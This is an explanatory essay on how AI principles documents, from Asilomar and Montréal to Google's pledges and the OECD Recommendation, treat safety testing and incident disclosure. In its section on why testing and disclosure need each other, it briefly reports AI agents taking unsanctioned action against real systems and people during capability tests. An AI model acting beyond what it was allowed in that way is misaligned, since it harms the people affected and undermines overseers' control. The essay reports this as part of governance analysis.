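# How AI ethics principles documents treat safety testing and incident disclosure

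## What AI principles documents are and what to ask of them

An AI principles document is a set of general norms for artificial intelligence (AI) that a government, international body, company or other group has adopted and published. Some are a single page and others are over a hundred, but the core is usually a list of values such as fairness, transparency, privacy and safety, with a sentence or paragraph on each. Avoiding harm is among the most common values, and Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) found it in 60 of the 84 documents they collected.

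To find out whether an AI system avoids harm, someone must test it, and when it fails in use, someone must tell those who can do something about it. Principles documents vary enormously in how much testing and disclosure they require, and in what happens to an organisation that does neither.

### Who writes them, and why so many appeared from 2017

Of the documents that Jobin and colleagues collected, 88% came out after 2016. A longer list kept by the AI Ethics Lab in Boston had 117 documents from 2015 to 2020, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), and private companies produced more of them than any other group. By contrast, of the 88 documents that Schiff, Biddle and colleagues (2020) reviewed in *What's Next for AI Ethics, Policy, and Governance?*, 50 came from public bodies, 20 from companies and 18 from non-governmental organisations. The difference is probably due to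 what each team counted, since Schiff and colleagues included national AI strategies in which ethics is only one theme.

AI principles documents appeared as machine learning was moving into hospitals, cars and factories. According to Jobin and colleagues, governments and companies were responding to fears about lost jobs, malicious use, biased decisions and systems for which nobody was accountable. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026) adds that whistleblowers at major AI companies had raised public concern by 2018.

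Concern about harm was only one motive. Schiff and colleagues distinguish six: doing social good, gaining a competitive advantage, planning change inside one's own organisation, influencing the world outside it, appearing responsible, and appearing to lead. Influencing the outside world can include using a voluntary code to head off stricter laws. The wish to appear to lead shows in India's strategy, which noted that the United States, Britain, France, Japan and China had already published theirs and concluded that India should "take the plunge". Schiff and colleagues had no systematic way of inferring motives, and they stress that one organisation can have several at once. Motives matter for testing and disclosure because an organisation that mainly wants to look responsible gets much of the benefit as soon as it publishes, whether or not it tests anything afterwards.

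### What legal force they carry

Most principles documents are soft law, which states expectations that no court or regulator can directly enforce. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) also counts technical standards and certification schemes as soft law, which it describes as quicker to develop and more plentiful than binding law. The instruments that matter for testing and disclosure come in six forms.

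| Instrument | Example | Who is to act on it | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company pledge | Google's AI principles (2018) | The company itself | None directly; the company can rewrite it |
| Ethics guideline | Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, by an expert group that the European Commission appointed (2019) | Anyone who builds or uses AI | None; it is advice |
| Intergovernmental recommendation | Recommendation on AI of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, or OECD (2019) | Chiefly governments | Political commitment only |
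| Code of conduct | Code for developers of advanced AI, from the G7 group of large economies (2023) | Companies that choose to follow it | Voluntary |
| Treaty | Council of Europe convention on AI (2024) | States that ratify it | Binding on those states once in force |
| Statute | The European Union's AI Act (2024) | Companies and others within its scope | Binding; authorities and courts enforce it |

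An intergovernmental recommendation is weaker than its formal wording may suggest. The OECD can adopt "Decisions", which bind its members, but for AI it chose a recommendation. The notes to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) explain that a recommendation carries only an expectation that governments "will do their best" to carry it out. A company that ignores it is not breaking any promise of its own.

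The Council of Europe (2026), a human-rights organisation of European states, describes its AI convention as the first legally binding international treaty in the field. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the convention enters into force only after five ratifications, including three by the organisation's member states. In October 2026 the Dutch government's Treaty Database, under *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the European Union, which is not a member state. The convention therefore still needed at least four more ratifications, including three by member states, to enter into force.

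Even then, parties have some choice about private companies. Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's obligations to them, while Ukraine has promised "other appropriate measures". The EU will rely on its AI Act. The treaty would therefore affect a company mostly through the law of the country where it operates. Golpayegani and colleagues explain that an EU regulation, such as the AI Act, binds private companies directly, without any national law to carry it out.

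It would be a mistake to read the table as a ranking of usefulness. A binding law can be vague and a voluntary code quite exact. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, looked for rules relevant to general-purpose AI in places that host no frontier developer, that is, no company training the most capable models of that kind. Their search covered risk assessment, testing, prohibitions and incident reporting. Only 22% of the provisions they found sat in binding law. Three-quarters of the binding instruments did not define general-purpose AI at all, and the careful definitions clustered in guidance and strategy papers, where they matter least. Outside the EU, none of these jurisdictions had placed a binding duty on model developers to evaluate their models. (The sample leaves out the United States and China.)

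### Safety, security, robustness and reliability

The OECD puts "robustness, security and safety" under a single heading, and many others also group these terms. Jobin and colleagues put safety and security in one category when they sorted their 84 documents. The terms overlap but describe different properties, and someone checking for one can easily miss another.

Suppose a hospital buys software that reads chest X-rays. The software is reliable if it consistently performs as intended in ordinary conditions. It is robust if it still does so when conditions change, such as when the hospital replaces its scanner or starts to treat a different group of patients. It is secure if it withstands people who try to tamper with it or steal data through it. Safety is the broadest of these ideas and means that using the software should not lead to harm, whatever the cause. Software could read nearly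 every scan as its makers intended and still be unsafe because doctors come to trust it and stop looking at the images themselves.

Safety testing means checking, before or after release, whether a system works as intended and what harm it can do. For the X-ray software, a developer might measure accuracy on ordinary scans, which tests reliability but reveals little about the other three properties. In red-teaming, people deliberately try to make the system fail or cause harm, for instance by feeding it doctored images. This comes closer to testing security, and often safety too, and the developer's own staff can do it.

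External testing requires testers who do not work for the developer and whose findings the developer does not control. The second condition matters in practice because a consultant whose contract lets the developer suppress the results is barely independent.

### Incidents, hazards and near misses

When something goes wrong, the main distinction is whether anyone was harmed. In *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, written for the OECD, Perset and Aranda (2024) define an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, and an AI hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. If X-ray software misses a tumour and the patient goes untreated, that is an incident. If a radiologist spots the tumour in time, it is a near miss, which Perset and Aranda class as a kind of hazard.

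Not everyone uses these words this way. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) notes that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, counts "near harm" events as incidents. Legislators have added narrower terms, such as "serious incident" in the EU and "critical safety incident" in California. Whether a promise to report "all incidents" covers the radiologist's catch therefore depends on which definition applies.

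### Four audiences for disclosure

"Disclosure" is incomplete until one knows who receives the information. There are four possible audiences, and they have different uses for it.

An authority, such as a regulator, can investigate, compare reports from several companies and perhaps order a change. Other developers may have the same flaw in their products, especially if they built on the same model. Affected people need to know so that they can protect themselves, contest a decision or seek compensation; the patient with the missed tumour may not know that software read the scan. The public includes journalists, researchers and prospective buyers, who can put pressure on a developer that an authority has not acted against.

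Much of what the public learns about AI incidents comes from incident databases. Schwab and colleagues report that the AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. These databases depend heavily on news coverage and voluntary submissions, so greater attention may explain some of the increase.

Disclosure that suits one audience can be bad for another. Publishing a security hole before anyone has fixed it helps attackers, which is a decent reason to tell an authority first and in confidence. But a report that stays confidential doesn't help the patient, or a second hospital running the same software.

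### Why testing and disclosure need each other

Testers work under controlled conditions and look for failures they have thought of. According to Sidhu and colleagues, they miss behaviour that emerges only in use, attacks, and uses that nobody planned for. Suppose the X-ray developer tested its software on scans from three hospitals, and the software does badly on an older scanner at a fourth. If staff there do not report the errors, the developer's next round of tests will probably leave out older scanners again. Developers need such reports even when they use automated monitoring. In one analysis of generative AI cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents.

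Incident disclosure also depends on safety testing. An authority that receives a report of harm needs test records to learn whether the developer had already seen the flaw, and later needs a new test to learn whether the repair works.

Testing can also cause incidents. Schwab and colleagues report that in July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests advanced models) and two frontier developers published accounts of AI agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people during capability tests. The institute recorded nineteen such events across ten evaluation runs. A reporting duty that began only at release would not have covered any of them.

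Near misses should be included in this exchange because they give warning before anyone is harmed. Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk industries routinely monitor near misses, and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

### Five questions for any document

With this vocabulary in hand, five questions bring out how much a given document requires:

1. Who must test, and when?
2. Against what measure do they test, and does an outsider check the result?
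3. Which failures must someone report, and do near misses count?
4. Whom must they tell, and by when?
5. What follows if nobody complies?

An invented but typical principle is "AI systems should be safe and reliable." The grammatical subject is "AI systems", so the sentence gives no person or company a task or deadline. It doesn't specify how safety would be measured or who would measure it. It describes a good outcome but doesn't mention bad ones, so it doesn't establish what to report or to whom. "Should" carries no consequence. A company that spent six months with outside red-teamers and a company whose engineers tried the product for an afternoon could both put this sentence on their websites, and it would be very hard to show that either had broken it.

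A second invented text sets specific requirements. Before release and after every major update, the developer must have an independent laboratory test the system against a named, published standard. It must report any injury, and any near miss that could have caused one, to the regulator within fifteen days, and must tell the affected people as soon as it knows who they are. A developer that fails to meet these requirements may not sell the system. This text is specific enough that readers can dispute every detail; fifteen days may be too long, for example, and the standard may be a poor one. The first four answers do not need a statute, since a company could write them into a voluntary pledge. The fifth is harder for soft law to provide, although an organisation without legal powers can still penalise companies, for example by naming those that miss a deadline.

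*The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* records the complaint that vague, abstract principles give no direction on how to implement them. But a principle meant to cover both spam filters and surgical robots, and to last for decades, can hardly specify a test for each, and its drafters may have expected others to supply the details. So it is reasonable to ask the five questions about a principle together with the forms, codes and laws that people have since built on it.

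## The first charters and the studies that compared them

In 2017 and 2018, people who agreed that AI should be safe had very different ideas about what should happen when it fails. Three early charters, from a gathering of researchers, a university and a company, show the range of views.

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) are 23 short items that academics and technology executives worked out at an invitation-only conference in California. The institute, a non-profit founded in 2014, has since collected 5,720 signatures for them.

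The Montréal Declaration (2018) took a year to write. The Université de Montréal launched the work in November 2017, and over 500 citizens, experts and others took part in about 15 workshops. The declaration has ten principles, each with numbered clauses.

Google published seven AI principles in 2018. According to a notice from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), the company was responding to an outcry over Project Maven, a US Department of Defense contract. Google replaced the principles with a shorter text in February 2025, and its *Our AI Principles* now has three headings.

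| Text | On testing | On failure | Whom to tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2017 | Systems should be safe and secure, "verifiably so where applicable and feasible" | "If an AI system causes harm, it should be possible to ascertain why" | Nobody |
| Montréal Declaration, 2018 | Tests before release, open to public authorities and stakeholders | Errors, unexpected effects, security breaches and data leaks "must imperatively be reported" | Authorities, stakeholders and those affected; in dangerous sectors, the public too |
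| Google, 2018 | "In appropriate cases, we will test AI technologies in constrained environments" | Monitoring after release, also "in appropriate cases" | Nobody |
| Google, 2025 | "Rigorous design, testing, monitoring, and safeguards" | Monitoring | Nobody; a general promise to share what it learns from safety research |

### Asilomar: finding the cause

The Asilomar AI Principles include a rule called "failure transparency", which requires less than its name suggests. A developer satisfies it by being able to trace the cause of a harm, even if it tells no one outside the company. If X-ray software misses a tumour, for example, its maker should be able to work out whether the fault lay in the training scans, the hospital's new scanner or the way doctors used the result, but it need not tell the hospital or the patient. The rule applies only when harm occurs, so it doesn't cover a near miss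 in which a radiologist spots the tumour in time.

The rule set a demanding technical goal, since engineers in 2017 could seldom trace a neural network's output to a cause. The goal was also worthwhile, because a report that can't explain the failure is of limited use to whoever receives it. But the drafters treated transparency mainly as a property of the system. Only one principle, on courts, gives anyone a checking role. Under it, an AI system involved in a judicial decision should provide an explanation that "a competent human authority" can audit.

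Hibbard (2017), in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, objected almost at once that the two Asilomar transparency principles were "much too narrow". He expected many actions of advanced AI systems to be too complex and subtle for people to perceive, and he wanted openness about what such systems are for and how they work. His point also applies to failures, because an inquiry that begins only after somebody notices harm will miss any harm that goes unnoticed.

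### Montréal: telling people

The Montréal Declaration goes much further, in clauses under two principles. The first, prudence, requires a system to meet "strict reliability, security, and integrity requirements" and undergo tests before it reaches the market, whether it is free or paid for. The tests must not endanger people or damage their quality of life, reputation or psychological integrity, and they must be open to the relevant public authorities and stakeholders.

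According to the record on openparliament.ca, Marc-Antoine Dilhac, the philosopher who led the drafting, later told Canadian MPs that the reliability criteria covered not only the algorithm but also the databases and other algorithms around it and the context of use, giving aircraft as an example. On that reading, a developer who had tested an X-ray model on stored images would still have to test it in a working hospital, with the scanners and staff it will be used with.

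Under a later prudence clause, companies and public bodies in sectors that could seriously endanger people or the organisation of society "should" tell the public worldwide about the errors and flaws that come to light. Without the text that follows, this clause would suggest that disclosure was meant only for dangerous sectors, and only as a recommendation.

The stricter clause in the Montréal Declaration, under democratic participation, covers operating errors, unexpected or undesirable effects, security breaches and data leaks in any sector. Whoever discovers one "must imperatively" make sure that authorities, stakeholders and affected people hear of it. The clause doesn't require that anyone was harmed, so near misses count. Together, the declaration's two clauses name three of the four audiences for disclosure (authorities, affected people and the public). The fourth, other developers,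 could read whatever became public.

Taken literally, though, the stricter clause is unworkable, because systems that learn from data constantly make operating errors. A spam filter misfiles messages every day, and no authority wants a report on each one. The clause sets no severity threshold, deadline or form of report, and it doesn't identify the relevant authority. The document also doesn't specify who runs the tests. Giving authorities and stakeholders access to a test is weaker than external testing, since the developer may still design the test and choose what to measure.

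The responsibility principle could also encourage testing. Under this principle, it is not reasonable to blame those who developed or used a system that has caused harm if the system "is proven to be reliable" and people used it as intended. Good test records would therefore protect a developer. But developers could also choose tests they expect to pass, and the text contains no measure of reliability that would distinguish these from more demanding tests.

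None of this is binding. The Montréal Declaration is addressed to any person, organisation or company that "wishes to take part", and it calls itself an "open guidance document" that others should revise as knowledge changes. It concedes that its principles "remain general and abstract", although at least those on disclosure are more specific than that description suggests.

### Google: testing at its own discretion

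Google was writing about itself in its 2018 principles, so it could say "we will" throughout, which neither of the other charters could. It described the principles as "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development". The third principle, "Be built and tested for safety", commits the company to designing systems that are "appropriately cautious" and to seeking to follow best practices in AI safety research.

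Google decides which cases are "appropriate" for testing, so an outsider who learned that it had released an untested product could not show that it had broken its promise. Google would also rely on its own judgment where there is a material risk of harm, going ahead only if it believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. Safety tests would presumably inform that belief, but nobody outside the company would see the calculation.

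Google also did not promise to tell anyone about failures. It promised people "appropriate opportunities for feedback, relevant explanations, and appeal", which might help someone who already suspects that a system has treated them badly. It promised to publish research, best practices and educational materials too, but it could keep all of these promises without disclosing any incidents.

The February 2025 replacement is best known for dropping Google's vows not to use AI for weapons or surveillance, which Dawn's *Google pledge against using AI for weapons vanishes* (2025) reported. In *Responsible AI*, the post that announced the change, Google justified it by saying that AI had become a general-purpose technology with billions of users, and that bodies such as the G7 and the International Organization for Standardization had published common frameworks. It also pointed to a global competition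 for AI leadership, which it believed democracies should win.

The new wording on testing is if anything a little stronger, because it drops "in appropriate cases". But in the old text, Google promised "we will test", and it now lists "employing rigorous design, testing, monitoring, and safeguards" among the ways it pursues AI responsibly. This reads as a description of how the company works, which is harder to break than a promise. More importantly, a company can delete its own commitments, as Google did with its weapons pledge, which was among the most specific in the 2018 text and lasted less than seven years.

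A company with vague principles may still do a lot of testing. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) describes reviews before every launch and more than 350 red-teaming exercises by one internal team in 2025. Google gave the UK AI Security Institute early access to its Gemini 3 model, obtained assessments from independent evaluators, including Apollo Research, and published a report on why it judged the model safe to deploy. This is the company's own account, but outside bodies could contradict the part that concerns them. The wording of the principles doesn't require any of this work, so Google could stop all of it without changing them.

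### Counting principles

By the end of 2018, researchers had enough charters to compare them in bulk. Their studies led many people to believe that the world agreed on AI safety.

In *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles*, Zeng, Lu and Huangfu (2018) collected 27 sets of principles, 13 from academic and non-profit groups, four from governments and ten from industry. They chose ten topics, such as privacy, safety and accountability, and drew up a short list of keywords for each. They expanded these lists with word2vec, which represents each word as a vector (a list of numbers) and gives similar vectors to words that appear in similar contexts. They compared each keyword's vector *u* with a candidate word's vector *v* using cosine similarity, (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|), which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. They ranked the candidates by this score and kept words from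 the top until they reached one whose meaning was clearly too far from the keyword's.

A document "covered" a topic if it contained any word on the topic's list. Its coverage was the number of topics covered, divided by ten.

This test is quick and easy to repeat, but it is also very easy to pass. The Harmonious Artificial Intelligence Principles, one of the 27 sets, covered eight of the ten topics and tied for seventh place, although Zeng and colleagues note that it did so "without going through much of the details". When they ranked documents by the number of different keywords instead, it fell to sixteenth. The software company SAP rose from joint fourteenth by topic to tenth by keyword because it wrote at length about fewer topics.

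The keyword list for safety included "safety", "validation", "verification" and "test", but also "controllable", "under control" and "human control". A charter that requires tests before release therefore scores the same as one that only expresses a hope that humans will stay in control. A charter that argued against mandatory tests would also score the same, since it would have to use the word "test".

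Incident disclosure is captured less well, because none of the ten topics was about it. In Montréal's strict reporting clause, the original keyword that matches is "security", from "security breaches". The clause would count as evidence of concern for security, and the data would not record the duty to tell people.

Zeng and colleagues were aware of some of this. They note that "race" can refer to an arms race or to ethnicity, and that the Asilomar drafters separated two kinds of transparency that most others treated as one. They also warn that low coverage may only reflect a different emphasis. Even so, they concluded that many AI companies had not taken safety seriously. A count of words in charters is weak evidence for or against that conclusion, though it may well have been true in 2018.

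### Reading instead of counting

For their 2019 survey, Jobin and colleagues read all 84 documents and coded them by hand. A human coder can recognise a demand for testing that never uses the word "test", and can ignore irrelevant uses of the word. The survey grouped its findings under eleven headings, five of which appeared in more than half of the documents: transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence (avoiding harm), responsibility and privacy.

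Jobin and colleagues' other main finding was substantial disagreement over how to interpret the principles, why they matter, whom they concern and how to put them into practice. This counts against citing the survey as proof of a global consensus, as readers often do. Most questions about testing and disclosure are about whom the principles concern or how to put them into practice.

In *Principled Artificial Intelligence*, Fjeld, Achten and colleagues (2020) compared 36 prominent documents and identified 47 principles, which they grouped into eight themes. The theme of safety and security appeared in 81% of the documents. Requirements for evaluation or auditing, monitoring bodies and remedies for people harmed by automated decisions came under a different theme, accountability, so a document could count towards the 81% without calling for any of them.

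Fjeld and colleagues saw a "normative core" in the eight themes, but they also described differences in how charters interpreted them. Those differences are more informative about testing than the themes themselves, because two charters can share a theme even if one asks for an independent audit and the other only expresses a hope that systems will be secure.

*Mapping AI Ethics* (Gornet, Delarue and colleagues, 2024), the largest of these studies, returned to counting with better tools. The team started with 730 documents cited in earlier studies and inventories. They first removed documents they could not access, then drafts and texts without an official English version, then texts that did not discuss AI ethics, and finally those that did not prescribe anything, which left 436. Three of the four annotators judged a tenth of the original list a second time without seeing the first verdict,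 and their agreement was good (a Fleiss's kappa of 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

Gornet and colleagues cut the texts into 40-word segments and used software to group words that tended to occur together, rather than starting from a list of topics. The groups fell into three broad categories: technical writing, regulation, and business and innovation. Regulatory texts used words such as "must" and "shall", while technical texts relied more on descriptive words such as "used" and "often". Technical vocabulary also differed greatly from both legal and management vocabulary.

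That distance could be a practical problem for safety testing, because someone has to turn "must be safe" into a measurement, and the people who write the duties and the people who know how to measure seem to be writing different documents. One encouraging exception is that, among the documents that mention doing good or avoiding harm, technical and regulatory texts used very similar terms. But the wording may be similar because both kinds of text are general, just as easily as because they share an understanding, and the method can't distinguish the two.

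About a fifth of the documents in the study ran to more than 10,000 words, contrary to the common complaint that charters are all short and of little practical use.

The percentage of AI principles documents that a study finds to cover safety depends largely on its method. Gornet and colleagues filtered their collection with Jobin's keywords and found 83 documents on doing good or avoiding harm, which is 19% of the total. Jobin and colleagues had found avoidance of harm alone in 71% of theirs. The collections differ in size, but 73 of Jobin's documents are in both. Part of the gap probably arises because Gornet and colleagues matched keywords, while Jobin and colleagues judged passages.

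Such methods also miss rare subjects. Gornet and colleagues give the example of power struggles, which some of the documents discuss but the model left out because they are not statistically central. Incident disclosure may have been missed for the same reason. "Impact assessment" is among the fifteen most frequent phrases in the collection, but no phrase about testing or reporting failures is.

More recent work has begun to count duties instead of themes. In their 2026 survey, Schwab and colleagues examined each provision separately and looked for explicit references to testing and incident reporting. This allowed them to distinguish binding duties from advice, which they could not have done by counting themes.

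### Why agreement on principles may not be enough

Brent Mittelstadt, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019) that the apparent consensus was a poor guide to what developers would do. He based this argument on a comparison with medicine.

AI charters, he observed, had converged on principles much like the four classic ones of medical ethics: respect for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. These work tolerably well in medicine, so one might expect them to work in AI. But in medicine they rest on four supports:

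1. *A common aim.* Doctors share the goal of promoting the patient's health, and they owe the patient a duty of loyalty. AI developers have no single aim of this kind, and a company's duties to its shareholders can conflict with the interests of the people its systems affect.
2. *A professional history.* Medicine has had centuries to work out what a good doctor does. AI development draws people from many disciplines and has no comparable tradition.
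3. *Proven methods for putting principles into practice.* Hospitals have ethics committees, review procedures and a stock of decided cases. AI developers had few tested ways to get from "avoid harm" to a design decision.
4. *Accountability.* A negligent doctor can face a lawsuit and lose the licence to practise. Most AI developers faced no equivalent, apart from those working in fields that already had strict rules.

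Mittelstadt concluded that shared principles alone would not produce ethical AI, and that their abstract wording hid deep political and moral disagreements. He did not want to abandon the principles. His proposals included licensing the developers of high-risk AI and focusing more on the ethics of organisations than on that of individual professionals.

The third and fourth supports matter most for testing and disclosure. The Montréal Declaration contains a reporting duty stricter than many laws impose, but it gives developers no procedure for carrying out the duty and sets no penalty for ignoring it. The comparison with medicine can be disputed, since medicine has a flawed record of admitting errors and some AI developers, such as makers of medical devices, already work under demanding rules. But both points suggest that accountability matters more than professional tradition, so the core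 of the argument still holds.

A common reply is that soft law can lead to binding rules, because principles give legislators a vocabulary and show them what a society is prepared to accept. Gornet and colleagues cite a 2021 chapter by Lyse Langlois and Catherine Régis for the view that charters are a stepping stone to regulation. Both were on the team that wrote the Montréal Declaration, so they had some stake in the answer. The usual example is the EU's AI Act, which followed a set of voluntary guidelines.

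However, principles do not automatically become binding over time. AGORA's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023), an entry in an archive of AI policy documents, contains a state resolution that repeats the Asilomar rules on safety and failure transparency word for word. The principles reached the legislature six years after their publication, but a concurrent resolution of this type expresses an opinion and puts no duty on any company.

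Anyone who makes this reply concedes most of what Mittelstadt claimed. If principles matter because they may one day become law, the law supplies the missing accountability. It is still disputed whether charters speed up legislation or delay it by making it look unnecessary. Both seem plausible, and the comparative studies can't settle the question because they examined what charters contain, not what happened afterwards.

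### Enforcement, and the effect of reading a code

Soft law can have some enforcement of its own, for example when an association expels members who break its code. For *A Global Perspective of Soft Law Programs for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant looked for such arrangements in 634 programmes from 2001 to 2019, which included standards and certification schemes as well as charters. Only about three in ten publicly mentioned any mechanism for enforcing or implementing their provisions.

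That figure probably overstates enforcement. An internal training course could qualify as implementation, and a mechanism that exists on paper may never have been used. Some organisations may have procedures that they don't publish, but these are of little use to an outsider deciding how much to rely on a charter.

*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), by Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill, tested whether reading a code changes developers' decisions even without enforcement, and found no effect. The code belongs to the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional body for computing, and covers software in general. The researchers gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers eleven short scenarios, each requiring an ethical decision. They explicitly told some participants to consider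 the code and gave a control group no such instruction.

This is one experiment, with a single brief exposure and questions about imagined situations. The sample could have been too small to detect a small effect, and a code that a company teaches for years might do more. But the setting favored the code in some ways, because participants had just read it and faced no deadline, no manager and no penalty for choosing well. A developer who finds a flaw the week before a launch faces all three, and will probably need to cite something firmer than a principle.

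## The OECD AI Principles

Governments, rather than researchers or companies, adopted the OECD AI Principles. The principles are part of the Recommendation on AI that the OECD, which has 38 mostly high-income member countries, agreed in May 2019 and revised in 2023 and 2024. A developer who wants to delay a launch because of a flaw can therefore cite a text that their government has probably endorsed. But the principles contain little about testing and nothing about reporting failures. OECD staff and committees have since added much of the missing detail in separate papers, which have less formal standing than the Recommendation.

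### The clauses on safety and accountability

Of the five principles, 1.4 (robustness, security and safety) and 1.5 (accountability) are the most relevant to safety testing and incident disclosure. Giardini and Fritz (2024), in *The 2024 update to the OECD AI Principles*, compared the old and new wording and found that the May 2024 revision added clauses to 1.4 and moved the provisions on traceability and risk management from 1.4 to 1.5.

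| Clause | Content | Who is to act | Change in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4(a) | Systems work properly, without "unreasonable" safety or security risks, in normal use, foreseeable misuse and adverse conditions | Nobody named | Mention of security risks added |
| 1.4(b) | People can override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks undue harm or shows undesired behaviour | Nobody named | New |
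| 1.4(c) | Mechanisms strengthen the integrity of information, while respecting freedom of expression | Nobody named | New |
| 1.5(a) | Accountability for the proper working of systems and for respecting the other principles | AI actors | Little |
| 1.5(b) | Traceability of datasets, processes and decisions | AI actors | Moved from 1.4 |
| 1.5(c) | Systematic risk management in each phase of a system's life | AI actors | Moved from 1.4 and expanded |

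Clause 1.4(a) doesn't assign anyone a task, but its list of conditions is a useful guide to what to test. For the X-ray software, normal use means ordinary scans, foreseeable misuse includes a tired doctor accepting every result unchecked, and adverse conditions might include a new scanner or an attacker. A developer can hardly know how the software behaves under all these conditions without trying them, so the clause implies a good deal of testing. It doesn't specify how much risk is "unreasonable", so developers can set that level themselves.

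The override clause, 1.4(b), applies when a system risks causing undue harm or exhibits "undesired behaviour", so it covers near misses. If a radiologist at one hospital catches a tumour that the software missed, someone should be able to switch the software off or have it repaired. But the developer could satisfy the clause by repairing the software at that hospital, without telling other hospitals that run the same version.

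The revision also addressed misuse in principle 1.2, on human rights and democratic values, which says AI actors should have safeguards, such as human oversight, against risks from uses outside a system's intended purpose and from intentional or unintentional misuse. This is stricter than the Montréal Declaration, which spares developers from blame when a system is proven reliable and people used it as intended. Under the OECD's text, a developer who knows that doctors tend to over-rely on its software can't address the problem with only a warning in the manual.

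The accountability clauses apply to "AI actors", meaning all those who play an active part in a system's lifecycle, including organisations that deploy or operate it. A hospital that uses a system is therefore an AI actor, as is the system's developer. Under 1.5(b), AI actors should keep records of datasets, processes and decisions that allow analysis of the system's outputs and "responses to inquiry". As with the Asilomar rule on failure transparency, a company can comply by keeping good records and disclosing information only when asked.

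The Recommendation's definition of the AI system lifecycle includes a phase in which developers "test, evaluate, verify and validate". Clause 1.5(c) calls for risk management in each phase of the lifecycle, so AI actors should manage risks while testing, as in every other phase. However, the definition only describes what a lifecycle "typically" involves. A company that skipped testing would find it hard to claim that its risk management was systematic, but one that ran a few easy tests could plausibly make that claim.

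Under recommendation 2.3, governments should also consider providing controlled environments where companies can test AI systems and scale them up. The stated aim is to help systems move from research to deployment. Companies do not have to use these environments before releasing a system.

None of the principles calls on anyone to report an incident. Principle 1.3 uses the phrase "responsible disclosure", but it concerns how a system works: its capabilities and limitations, the fact that people are dealing with AI, the factors behind a decision, and the information that someone adversely affected needs to challenge an output. A developer of tumour-detection software could therefore describe its system well, perhaps including a known weakness on older scanners, without reporting any individual tumour it missed.

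Giardini and Fritz work on a database that sorts 74 regulatory requirements from AI rules around the world under the OECD's principles. When the OECD's revision moved risk management to a different heading, they had to move requirements on risk assessment and risk monitoring to accountability. Accountability's share of the requirements rose to 32% and safety's share fell, most sharply in Canada, although no country had changed its law. They also filed duties to notify authorities of incidents under principle 1.4, which doesn't mention notification. Anyone who looks up "safety" in the OECD's text or in the database will therefore miss the clause that comes closest to requiring tests, and may think the principles contain a reporting duty that appears only in national laws.

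### What governments have committed to

An OECD recommendation carries a political commitment and the expectation that governments will do their best. The OECD's *Evolving with innovation*, a post on the 2024 update, defends this arrangement, arguing that each country can adapt the principles to its own conditions "at a manageable pace". By then 47 jurisdictions, including the European Union, had endorsed them. A binding text with specific duties would almost certainly have attracted fewer. The drawback is that it is very hard to show that a government has not done its best.

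The Recommendation also "calls on all AI actors", companies included, to put the principles into practice, but the commitment is the governments' alone.

The OECD reports on implementation infrequently. Its digital policy committee did so in 2024 and concluded that governments were carrying out the Recommendation and that it remained relevant. The next report is due by May 2029, and later ones may be up to ten years apart. These reports cover how governments use the Recommendation in policy, so they are unlikely to show whether a particular company tested its product.

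In June 2019 the principles reached a wider audience through the G20, a group of major economies. Before G20 ministers met that month, The Japan Times (2019) noted that China and Russia would take part but had not signed up to the OECD's principles. The ministers then declared themselves "guided by the G20 AI Principles", which they drew from the OECD's Recommendation and attached in an annex. Their statement describes the principles as non-binding, and G20 leaders "welcomed" them later that month in Osaka. China and Russia thus became associated with much of the OECD's wording without adhering to the Recommendation or to its follow-up. The G20 text is based on the 2019 version of the Recommendation, which had no clause on override and repair.

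### Four kinds of harm

The principles contain no definition of a failure, and the OECD filled that gap in 2024. To count as an AI incident under the definition by Perset and Aranda, an event must lead, directly or indirectly, to at least one of four kinds of harm:

- injury or harm to the health of a person or group;
- disruption of the management and operation of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
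- harm to property, communities or the environment.

The same four kinds of harm apply to hazards. Harm to health includes harm to mental health. Harm to property includes financial loss and damage to an organisation's reputation, while damage to a person's reputation, hate speech and disinformation count as rights violations. In countries that treat elections as critical infrastructure, interference with them counts as disruption of critical infrastructure. The system need not malfunction or be on the market, since training a model on proprietary material could already infringe copyright.

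One case in the OECD's *From deepfake scams to biased AI* shows how the categories overlap. A faulty facial recognition match linked an Atlanta man to a handbag theft in Louisiana. He spent ten days in jail and lost thousands of dollars before investigators noticed that the real suspect had a small mole. This was at least a violation of his rights and a financial harm. If an officer had noticed the mole before the arrest, the case would have been a hazard instead.

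Perset and Aranda add a scale of severity. A serious incident involves, for example, a death, serious harm to health, or a serious and irreversible disruption of infrastructure. A disaster is a serious incident that disrupts a whole community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope. Several small incidents can add up to a serious one, which matters for software that makes the same minor error thousands of times. Each country may decide what counts as serious, so authorities in different countries may classify the same event differently even when they use the same terms.

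The OECD's definition of an incident, like Montréal's reporting clause, has no minimum severity, so it would be a poor basis for deciding what must be reported. It works better for collecting and comparing cases, which is mainly how the OECD has used it.

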